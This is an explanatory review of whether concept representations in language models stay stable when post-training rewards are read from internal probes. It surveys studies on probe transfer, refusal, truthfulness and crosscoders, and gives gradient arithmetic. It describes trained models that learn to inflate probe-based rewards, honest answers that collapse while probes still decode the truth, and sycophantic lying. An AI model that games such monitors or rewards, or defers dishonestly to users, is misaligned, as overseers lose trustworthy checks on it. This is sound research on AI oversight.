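# Does the stability of concepts under ordinary post-training carry over to rewards read from those concepts?

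## Ordinary post-training, concept readouts and the inference between them

A large language model learns in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions, declines harmful requests or reasons at length before it answers. Researchers who compare models before and after post-training often find that internal representations of concepts change little. For example, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the representation of truthfulness stays much the same, while the representation of refusal changes more.

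Newer work trains models on rewards read directly from such representations. If the representations stay as stable as they do under ordinary post-training, the reward keeps measuring the same concept throughout training, and the same representation can serve as a monitor afterwards. Otherwise, training may raise the reward without changing the behaviour.

### Activations, concept directions and probes

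For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models whose activations hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Examples with a concept and examples without it are often separated along a single direction in that space, called the concept direction. The simplest way to estimate the direction for truth, for example, is to subtract the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones.

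Suppose a toy model's activations hold only two numbers, which average (3, 2) on true statements and (1, 1) on false ones. The difference, (2, 1), is the concept direction. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The resulting score, w·x + b, is the readout. Setting w to the concept direction and b to −5.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. An activation of (3, 1) then scores 2×3 + 1×1 − 5.5 = 1.5, so the probe labels the statement true. An activation of (1, 2) scores −1.5, so the statement is labelled false.

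A linear probe's readout depends on only one direction in activation space, w. In the toy model, adding (−1, 2) to any activation leaves the readout unchanged, because 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0. With 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions like this, so an activation can move far without affecting the readout. But a small step along w can move an example across the decision boundary.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would not change if every readout in the toy model fell by 2. But the true statement that scored 1.5 would then score −0.5 and get the wrong label.

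### The main kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, to make example answers more probable. It is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference copy.

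In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the live model) generates its own answers. A reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, each with a strength of 0.5.

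Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of parameters that any of these methods has to train. They leave the original weight matrices unchanged and learn a correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million.

A KL penalty discourages the live model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference copy. It depends on activations only through these probabilities. The penalty averages log(p/q) over the tokens that the live model produces, where p is the live model's probability for a token and q is the reference copy's, and multiplies the average by a weight that the trainer chooses. A token with probability 0.5 in the live model and 0.25 in the reference contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the average before weighting.

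All of this is ordinary post-training if the objective depends on the model's text and not on its activations. Targeted pressure is training whose loss or reward comes from a concept readout. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write the general case as L = R + λω, where R is the usual task objective, ω is a loss term computed from the readout, and λ is its weight. In ordinary post-training, λ is zero.

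### The inference

The expectation that a concept will survive targeted pressure rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Ordinary post-training leaves concept representations nearly unchanged.
2. Training on a reward read from a concept is one more kind of post-training.
3. Therefore the concept will stay put under that training too.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use a version of it in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. They wanted to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, invent fewer facts. Checking each claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, so they did this only once, to label a data set, and fitted probes on the starting model's activations to predict the labels. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained corrects or withdraws doubtful claims, and the main part of its reward is a probe's estimate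 that the repair worked. To make this estimate, the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model as that copy processes the trained model's text.

After training, they wanted to run the same probe on the trained model to pick the best of several candidate repairs without keeping a second model in memory. They argue that a probe fitted on the starting model can be used this way because of the "shared initial state, as seen by prior work on effects of post-training", citing five studies.

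The five papers do support continuity between a model before and after fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make the small model GPT-2 medium less toxic. The model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every block of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular). The other three papers concern models trained to reason. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced the parts a model uses to check its own answers and found similar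 parts in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found closely related directions before and after fine-tuning for backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) combined a base model's own reasoning mechanisms with a classifier, taken from a reasoning model, that determines when to trigger them.

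None of these studies put a readout into the training objective. The toxicity experiment comes closest because it used a toxicity probe to help generate the rejected answers, but its loss depended only on text. The five citations are therefore relevant to the first premise but give no direct evidence for the second.

Prasad and colleagues expected their monitoring probes, which were not used for reward, to carry over to the trained model, but thought the reward probes might become less reliable because training had optimised against them. A comparison on a single training run showed almost no difference between the two sources of activations. This is encouraging, but in that set-up the reward was never read from the live model.

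Researchers also rely on the first premise alone when they fit a probe on one model and apply it to a descendant. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) builds ten linear probes and chooses their layers on a base model, then uses them to score a fine-tuned version of that model. Tsatsos calls the idea behind such reuse the "preserved-representation assumption" and points out that a model can keep most of a representation but not closely enough for a fixed classifier to work.

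### Three meanings of "stable"

A concept is stable in the weakest sense if it remains decodable, meaning that a refit probe (one fitted afresh on the changed model's activations) can still detect it. Suppose training moves the toy model's averages to (1, 3) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones. The old probe now gives both averages −0.5, so it no longer distinguishes them. But the averages still differ by (−1, 2), and a probe fitted along that direction separates them.

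A stricter meaning is that a frozen probe, fitted once and then applied with the same direction and threshold, keeps working. The two standards can give different results under ordinary training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refit probe's fell only to 0.792.

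Even within the stricter standard, a concept's direction may remain usable after the original threshold has stopped working well. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models distilled from them. Distillation had rotated the concept direction by 30 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by no more than about 0.04 on prompts from a source not used to fit the probes. At the default threshold of zero, however, the probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of harmless requests that sound dangerous on the distilled models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. A monitor with a fixed cutoff would therefore raise more false alarms. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so it would cancel a change that shifted every readout in a group by the same amount.

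"Stable" can also mean that the readout still goes with the same behaviour. Probes alone cannot show whether it does. Suppose we leave the activations that the probes read unchanged and alter only the toy model's later layers, so that it answers "true" to everything. The frozen and refit probes both still work perfectly, but their outputs no longer track the model's answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced something close to this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their model had to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and the training deliberately rewarded unproved claims that it does. When honest answers collapsed in runs on problems with two-level proofs, a linear probe fitted before the training could still read whether the conclusion followed.

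In two of the studies that Prasad and colleagues cite as evidence of continuity, the representation also largely persisted while the behaviour changed. The backtracking directions that Ward and colleagues derived from the base model and from its reasoning descendant have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the activations makes the reasoning model backtrack, but neither has that effect on the base model. The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is active in many places where no backtracking follows. In the toxicity experiment, the weights that promote toxic words survived DPO intact, and the model learned to avoid activating them. Fel and colleagues point out that a model can encode a concept without using it. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

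An auditor who can collect fresh labels needs only the concept to be decodable. A monitor that nobody recalibrates needs its frozen probe to stay accurate. A reward needs the readout to stay linked to behaviour, since the behaviour is what the trainer wants to change. Decoupling occurs when a readout changes without a matching change in the concept or behaviour it was meant to measure, and a decoupled reward reinforces the wrong thing. Drift is a broader term for any change in activations or concept directions during training, harmful or not.

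### Where targeted pressure differs

The second premise is that training on a reward read from a concept is like any other post-training. It may differ in four respects, the first of which is how much of the training signal involves the concept. An ordinary objective depends on everything that makes one text better than another, such as format, tone and correctness, so only some of the training signal, if any, involves a given concept direction. If the reward is the concept readout, each update favours changes that raise that readout.

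Trainers also use a KL penalty to keep the model being trained near its starting point. The penalty measures distance between output probabilities, but probes commonly read layers in the middle of the network, so the readout may shift even if the outputs stay steady.

The amount of training also matters, because some findings of stability may come from models that training barely changed. Tsatsos had to leave out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, which was too little change to test whether a probe still works after the model changes. Distillation on 800,000 examples lowered this similarity to between 0.79 and 0.96. Training on a reward for longer, or optimizing it more strongly, could change a model beyond the range that existing studies cover.

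Finally, a trainer can use the readout to update the weights in two ways. One is to pass gradients, the signals that set which way each weight moves, directly through the probe. An update can then raise a text's score without changing the text. The other is to treat the readout as a plain number, so that each update makes some texts more likely than others. Even then, if the probe reads the live model, the activations it reads shift from one update to the next. If it reads a frozen copy instead, the same text always gets the same score. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a generator of practice tasks on a probe's score, uses a frozen copy so that the generator cannot raise its reward by shifting the activations. *Drop the Act* (2026), which rewards reasoning that is not just for show, uses one to keep the scoring boundary fixed. Even with a frozen copy, the live model can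 still learn to write texts that the probe scores too highly.

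## What ordinary post-training preserves and what it moves

### Truthfulness

Du and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the first premise. They compared base models, mostly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with their post-trained descendants on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. Each base model had two descendants, the developer's finished assistant (Instruct) and a version that other researchers made using supervised fine-tuning alone (SFT).

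The truthfulness direction is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, read at the last token of the input in layer 12 of the Llama models. The statements are short, plainly true or plainly false, and about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics. The direction serves as the weights of a probe. Each probe was fitted on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth, so a probe that had only learned something about cities would score badly.

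The table gives their results for the Llama Instruct model. It compares the probe and direction fitted on that model ("own") with those fitted on the base model and applied unchanged.

| Statements | Own probe, accuracy | Base probe, accuracy | Own direction, steering | Base direction, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
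| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base probe came within 4 points of the Instruct model's own probe on all six sets, and beat it on three. On the SFT model the largest gap was 2.2 points. Results were similar on Mistral's Instruct model, where the largest gap was 4.7 points, again in the base probe's favour. Du and colleagues dropped the Mistral SFT model because it did no better than guessing on these statements, so the comparison leaves out the one descendant that fine-tuning seems to have damaged on this task.

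The steering columns show how well the direction can change the model's answers. Du and colleagues added it to the activations of false statements to push the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", and subtracted it for true statements to push the other way. For false statements, the score is (P after − P before) / (1 − P before), where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". This is the share of the possible increase that steering achieved. If P rises from −0.6 to 0.68, the score is 1.28/1.6 = 0.8. The base direction's score was always within 0.04 of the score for the model's own direction.

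Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction, so these probes were stable in the strict sense that a frozen probe kept working. The steering results are also some evidence that the direction stayed linked to behaviour, although the only behaviour tested was labelling a statement as true or false.

Du and colleagues also looked for where the models store facts. They took pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE". In the Llama family, the base model's map and those of its descendants had correlations of about 0.98 or higher, even for statements taken from the fine-tuning data.

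Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old knowledge representations and also develops new ones. If so, a frozen probe would keep working but would miss whatever the new representations encode.

### Refusal

The same paper reports the opposite result for refusal. In many chat models, adding a single direction to the activations causes refusals, and removing it suppresses them. When Du and colleagues computed this direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both models post-trained from it.

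They then added the directions to the models' activations on 100 harmless prompts and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The Instruct model's own direction made it refuse 100% of the prompts, while the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. But the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85%.

The 85% shows that a direction can keep much of its effect despite a low cosine similarity. It does not show which training stage moved refusal, because the SFT model is not an earlier version of the Instruct model. Different teams trained the two from the same base on different data.

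The method may also explain some of the contrast with truthfulness. Du and colleagues read truthfulness at the same layer and token in every Llama model, but for refusal they searched all layers and token positions and kept the most effective direction. If the search chose different layers for different models, that alone could make the cosine similarity low. They also added each direction at its original length, so a short base direction might have failed in the Instruct model because it was too weak.

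Cosine similarity is a rough guide to whether a probe will transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), compares it with a version that gives more weight to the dimensions in which activations vary most. Across pairs of truth datasets, the weighted version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. To see how the two measures can differ, suppose activations vary along the first of two dimensions and stay constant along the second. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.32, but their weighted similarity is 1 because they rank every example identically. The second dimension adds the same amount to every example's readout, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

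A direction can also change with the prompt, without any training. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on bare statements mostly had low cosine similarity with probes fitted on the same statements preceded by an instruction to judge their correctness. The bare-statement probes also performed worse on activations from prompts with the instruction, and the drop was larger for factual statements than for arithmetic. A low cosine similarity between a base model's direction and a tuned model's is therefore weak evidence that the concept changed. The steering results are stronger evidence that refusal changed.

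### Stability where training was not aiming

Developers post-train assistants partly to make them refuse harmful requests, but they have much less reason to change how a model represents the fact that Kozhikode is in India. The base probe already classified 77% to 97% of the statements correctly on the base Llama model. Developers do want truthful assistants, but that mainly concerns a model's outputs, while Du and colleagues' probes tested whether its internal representations distinguish true statements from false ones.

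Du and colleagues found that the concept of truthfulness stayed stable and the concept of refusal changed. On this reading, that is because training largely left truthfulness alone but targeted refusal. A reward computed from a concept readout also targets that concept by design, so refusal would be the better precedent, even if the concept trainers want to reward is truthfulness.

Ying and colleagues found a similar split within truthfulness. They built a dataset of sycophantic lies. A model first answers a science or mathematics question unaided, then gets the same question with a message from a user who claims expertise and states a preferred answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, that counts as a lie.

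The researchers fitted probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on these lies. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models (70B and 8B), but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Chat models are known to be more sycophantic than base models, so the part of truthfulness that moved is tied to a behaviour that post-training changes. Du and colleagues could not have seen this movement because their statements involved no user to please.

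Sycophantic lies remained decodable in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. A single probe fitted on all the kinds of truth and lying together detected them well. But steering the model with this probe's general direction slightly reduced its confidence in correct answers, while steering with directions specific to one kind of truth raised it. A direction can therefore classify many kinds of falsehood even if the model does not use it to choose its answers.

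Training does not always change the representations behind the behaviour it targets. In the toxicity experiment described earlier, preference training targeted toxic text but left the weights that promote it intact. Knowing what training targets may therefore help predict where representations will change, but it is not enough on its own.

### Did base models have a refusal concept to preserve?

Another possible explanation for the refusal result is that the base model barely represented refusal, so post-training had to build the concept almost from nothing. The low similarity would then be weak evidence about what happens to an established concept when training targets it.

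Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) give evidence against this explanation in *Base LLMs refuse too*. The base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, refusal depended on a single direction both before and after chat training, and a direction taken from the chat model could cause or prevent refusals in the base model. They concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

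Du and colleagues checked their refusal result on the same two model families and concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction. The findings are compatible because one transfer went from base to chat and the other from chat to base. A chat model's refusal direction can work in the base model even if the base model's direction works poorly in the chat model. A monitor or reward fitted before post-training depends on the transfer from base to chat.

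A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 was trained on unfiltered web text, which might explain why their base versions refuse. Kissane and colleagues also examined LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT and so cannot contain its refusals, and found evidence against the view that chat training only strengthens what is already present. The strength of a base model's refusal concept may therefore depend on how much assistant-like text was in its pre-training data.

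In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal in a model's components instead of its activations. They searched base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the other neurons in the layers they searched. The three unmodified models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful queries. A circuit of less than 1% of the neurons refused all of them, and the model without its circuit refused none.

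These perfect scores partly reflect the search method, which selected neurons so that the circuit produced refusals and the rest of the model complied. The search could therefore have assembled a refusal mechanism that the model does not normally use. A comparison with random removal is more informative. Removing the circuit raised the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests from 33–48% to 88–91%, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

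Yu and colleagues then followed the circuit through supervised safety training of Llama-3-8B, starting each search from the circuit they had found at the previous checkpoint. Successive circuits overlapped by 98% at first and by 78% after 20 checkpoints, where overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either circuit. But searches started from scratch on a single checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26%, and each circuit could produce refusals alone. The model evidently has several ways to refuse, so finding a different circuit after training doesn't necessarily mean the old one is gone.

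They also trained only the neurons in the circuit they had found before safety training. This produced safer models than training all the weights, and preserved more general ability. So the weak mechanism in a base model is enough for safety training to build on.

These results count against the strong form of the rival explanation. Recent base models do have a refusal mechanism, and the base direction still caused refusals on most harmless prompts in the SFT model. A weaker form remains possible, because refusal was less developed than truthfulness before post-training. But post-training also targeted refusal more directly, so comparing the two concepts cannot separate the two causes. A better test would use a concept that the starting model already represents well and that training then targets.

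### Comparing thousands of features at once

All these studies chose their concepts in advance. A crosscoder compares the two models without a preset list of concepts. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one concept. For example, the activation for a sentence about the Seine might combine a feature for rivers with one for France.

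A crosscoder does the same for a base model and a tuned model together. It computes one set of feature strengths for each token, but every feature has two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Researchers compare the vectors' lengths by calculating the tuned model's share of their sum. If a feature's vector has length 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model, the share is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means that it appears only in the tuned model.

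This comparison doesn't account for the vectors' directions. A feature can count as shared even if its vector points in different directions in the base and tuned models, and a frozen probe might then fail. Crosscoder results are therefore mainly evidence about the weakest sense of stability, that a concept remains decodable.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the standard method can also make a concept that exists in both models appear to belong only to the tuned one. The method keeps the number of active features small by penalizing the length of their vectors in its loss. If the base model uses a concept only weakly, shrinking the concept's base vector to zero may minimize this loss. The crosscoder may also reconstruct the concept in the base model from a different set of features.

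The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed a check for these two errors. A second crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features and does not penalize length, largely avoided the problem.

The features it did assign to the chat model alone match what chat training teaches. Several respond to different reasons for refusing, such as requests for harmful instructions or for stereotypes about a group. Another responds when the user states something false, although Du and colleagues had found the general truthfulness direction well preserved in other models. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". About 40% of these features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the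 model's.

To test whether the features matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much this narrowed the gap between the output and the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct mattered at least as much as its features. The method also cannot be used to distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

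Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare two kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They applied each method separately to the same base models, using the same mathematics data. Both methods made the models much better at mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a common-sense test from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning left it at 76.1%.

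Most features were shared with the base model after either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning produced many features that were nearly exclusive to the tuned model and left others exclusive to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few of either kind, though the features most specific to the tuned model kept changing from one checkpoint to the next. Shi and colleagues used the kind of loss that Minder and colleagues criticised, so some of the apparently new features may be false. That problem affects both comparisons, though, and would not obviously produce such a large difference between them.

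Crosscoders may also exaggerate how much stays the same. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a crosscoder can use only a limited number of features for each activation, and that it reconstructs activations best by using them for common, shared patterns. Representing a rare change improves the reconstruction very little, even if that change controls an important behaviour. In tests on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including models that had learned false facts or learned to conceal a particular word, standard crosscoders failed to recover the features behind the new behaviours. A version with an extra loss term for the difference between the two models recovered them.

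A reward read from one concept could also produce a small, concentrated change. Even if most features are shared, the one that the reward depends on could have changed.

### An old representation with new inputs

Shi and colleagues also found evidence that reinforcement learning can work by activating features the base model already has. They looked at questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and identified 50 features that were more active in the trained model across five kinds of question. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of its wrong answers, depending on the test.

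In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a representation that reinforcement learning seems to reuse in this way. They trained language models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. In one version, reaching a ruler earned a reward and reaching a card index brought a punishment. For each outcome, they computed a direction from the model's activations on moves that led to it.

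The two directions were nearly opposite, and they also affected behavior unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more often and backtrack excessively. Adding the reward direction had the reverse effects. The results held when the researchers swapped the emoji or used a different training algorithm, and largely held when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

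Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis, meaning a representation of how well or badly things are going relative to the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) objects that their use of the term is too far from the ordinary concept of welfare, but the findings do not depend on the name.

The directions had the same steering effects in models that had never seen the maze, including models with no post-training. Han and colleagues conclude that the axis already existed and that training made use of it. But the axis distinguished good maze outcomes from bad ones only in the models trained on the maze, according to their online summary of *How's it going?*, so training had connected new inputs to an existing direction.

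This is another way a readout can change. A probe along the welfare axis would have given no useful signal about the maze before training and a clear one afterwards, even though the direction already existed. A preserved direction therefore does not guarantee that the readout for a given input stays the same. The change makes the probe more useful if the new input is a true case of the concept, but produces false positives if it is not.

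### Penalising sycophantic text

A student project at Stanford University comes close to the missing test. It used ordinary training to target a concept that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already represented. That model had already gone through post-training. It had to answer multiple-choice questions from users who always claimed that a wrong answer was right.

The project compared two rewards, both based only on text. One depended only on whether the answer was correct. The other also subtracted a penalty when a second language model judged that the reasoning deferred to the user. Training lasted 200 steps and used GRPO with a low-rank adapter and a KL penalty.

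The student measured sycophancy inside the model with a direction at layer 20, computed from answers to prompts that encouraged sycophancy and to prompts that discouraged it. Adding this direction, multiplied by two, to the starting model's activations raised its sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100, so the direction could strongly influence behaviour.

With the correctness reward alone, the judge's deference score fell by 3.0 points on 200 new questions, and the readout did not change significantly. With the added penalty, the deference score fell by 4.4 points in one run and 7.5 in another, but the readout rose by 0.29 and 0.22, indicating slightly more sycophancy. Both increases were statistically significant but small, about a tenth of the readout's normal variation between prompts.

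To find out why, the student ran the starting model on the text that the first penalised model had written. The readout rose by 0.32, almost the same as the 0.29 measured in the trained model. Training had therefore hardly changed how the model represented a given text. The model had learned to write different text, which the judge scored as less deferential and the probe scored as slightly more deferential.

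This is a limited counterexample to the idea that training moves whatever concept it targets. The training was short and changed behaviour only a little, whereas assistants get far more training to refuse harmful requests. The student also kept the original direction throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a refit probe would have found a different direction.

A fourth run added the readout to the penalty. During training, the readout was computed by running the starting model on each answer. It fell by 2.76, more than its normal variation between prompts, while the deference score did not change significantly. The text did not explain about 27% of the fall, because the trained model's activations had moved away from the sycophancy direction even on identical answers. This was a single run in which the readout dominated the reward, but it was the project's only run in which the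 student found that the weights had changed the readout of a given text.

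## How a training signal reaches a single concept

An ordinary training objective puts some pressure, intended or not, on every concept that affects the model's output. The gradient carries this pressure, so one way to measure it is to calculate how much of the gradient lies along a concept's direction.

### The share of the gradient

The gradient of the loss at an activation h is a vector g whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each number in h rises. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of g is the sum of its squared components along a full set of perpendicular directions. If g = (3, 4), its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, so the first axis accounts for 36% of it and the second for 64%.

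Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, apply this division to concepts. A concept with two classes needs one direction, and a concept with more classes needs several, which together span a subspace. Their probe for 16 parts of speech, for example, has 15 directions. They define the concept's share of the squared gradient as

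π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and both sums run over many tokens.

Any subspace contains some of the gradient by chance. The shares of a full set of d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random direction has a share of 1/d on average, and a random subspace with k dimensions has k/d. Enrichment is the concept's share divided by this chance share. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues express it as a base-2 logarithm, so each doubling is one bit. In a model whose activations hold 1,024 numbers, the 15-dimensional subspace for part of speech has a chance share of 15/1,024, or about 1.5%. A share of 2.9% would be a twofold enrichment, or one bit.

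A probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word, and the loss may be sensitive to word identity for reasons unrelated to the concept. To correct for this, the researchers fit a control probe to labels assigned at random to each word. Concept Energy is the real probe's enrichment minus the control's, both in bits. If the real probe's enrichment is 1 bit and the control's is 0.4, Concept Energy is 0.6 bits. Bits are logarithmic, so the real concept's enrichment is about 1.5 times the control's (2^0.6) when both are expressed as ratios.

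They measured it in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two small open models, using 19 public checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000 of pre-training. They tested 12 concepts: five statistics about how often words and word sequences occur, four grammatical properties, and three concepts related to meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a place. They fitted new probes at every layer and checkpoint so that they could track a concept even if it moved.

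Concept Energy stayed near zero for most concepts during the first 32 steps. From step 64 onwards it was positive in 87% of measurements on the smaller model and 90% on the larger one, but it was modest. In Pythia-410M, the median over this period ranged from 0.08 bits for a word's depth in the grammatical tree (1.06 times the control's enrichment) to 1.01 bits for word frequency (2.0 times). Part of speech had 1.3 times the control's enrichment.

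For most of the grammatical and semantic concepts, Concept Energy peaked early and then declined, but it usually remained positive long after probes could read the concepts well. The loss may therefore still put some pressure on a concept that stays decodable.

These measurements cover linguistic concepts during pre-training, not concepts like truthfulness or refusal during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss, so the method would apply there, but the sizes could differ. Squaring the gradient also discards its sign, so a concept that training always pushes in the same direction can have the same share as one that it pushes back and forth.

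The gradient is also very uneven. At a typical layer and checkpoint of Pythia-410M, it is about as concentrated as a gradient spread equally over 85 of the 1,024 directions. Some direction must then carry at least 1/85 of the squared gradient, which is 12 times the average. A concept that lay along that direction would be under much more pressure than you would expect from the medians.

### When the loss is the readout

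Suppose instead that the loss is a linear readout, w·h. Its gradient with respect to h is w at every activation, so all of the squared gradient lies along the concept direction. In the toy model with readout 2x + y − 5.5, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. With 4,096 dimensions, the concept direction has 4,096 times the average share per dimension, an enrichment of 12 bits. Converting the score to a probability changes the gradient's length but keeps it along w.

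Most proposals add a readout term to an ordinary objective, so the concept's share of the squared gradient falls between what each term would give alone. If the two terms' gradients are equally long and nearly perpendicular, that share is about half. If the readout's gradient is only a tenth as long, the share is still about 1%, roughly 40 times what chance would give.

These figures apply at the layer the probe reads. Later layers get no gradient from the readout because they don't affect it. At earlier layers, the gradient points in the direction that changes the readout fastest, which may differ from the direction that represents the concept there.

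### Dilution and cancellation

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these differences add up over a training run. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and ordinary training gives a concept an eightfold enrichment, which is higher than the medians above. The concept's share of the squared gradient is then 8/4,096, or about 0.2%. Its share of the gradient's length is the square root of this, about 4.4%.

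Over 10,000 steps of length 1, most of the pushes along the concept direction cancel if their signs are random. The typical net push grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it comes to 0.044 × √10,000, or 4.4 units. If a loss instead makes every step point the same way along the concept direction, the net push is 10,000 units.

| Training | Push along the concept per step | Sign | Net push after 10,000 steps |
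|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.044 | Random | about 4.4 |
| Ordinary | 0.044 | Constant | about 440 |
| Readout as loss | 1 | Constant | 10,000 |

The middle row shows that dilution, which makes each push smaller, accounts for a factor of about 23 in the gap, and cancellation accounts for a factor of 100, which would grow in a longer run. The assumed enrichment matters much less. Lowering it from eightfold to twofold would reduce the figure in the first row only from 4.4 to 2.2.

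The example compares the pressures on a concept but does not predict how far it will move. Training changes weights, which all inputs share, and its steps vary in length. A readout loss may also stop pushing, as a hinge loss does when the score passes a chosen margin and the gradient becomes zero. The example's most important assumption is that ordinary training pushes at random.

### Systematic pushes in ordinary training

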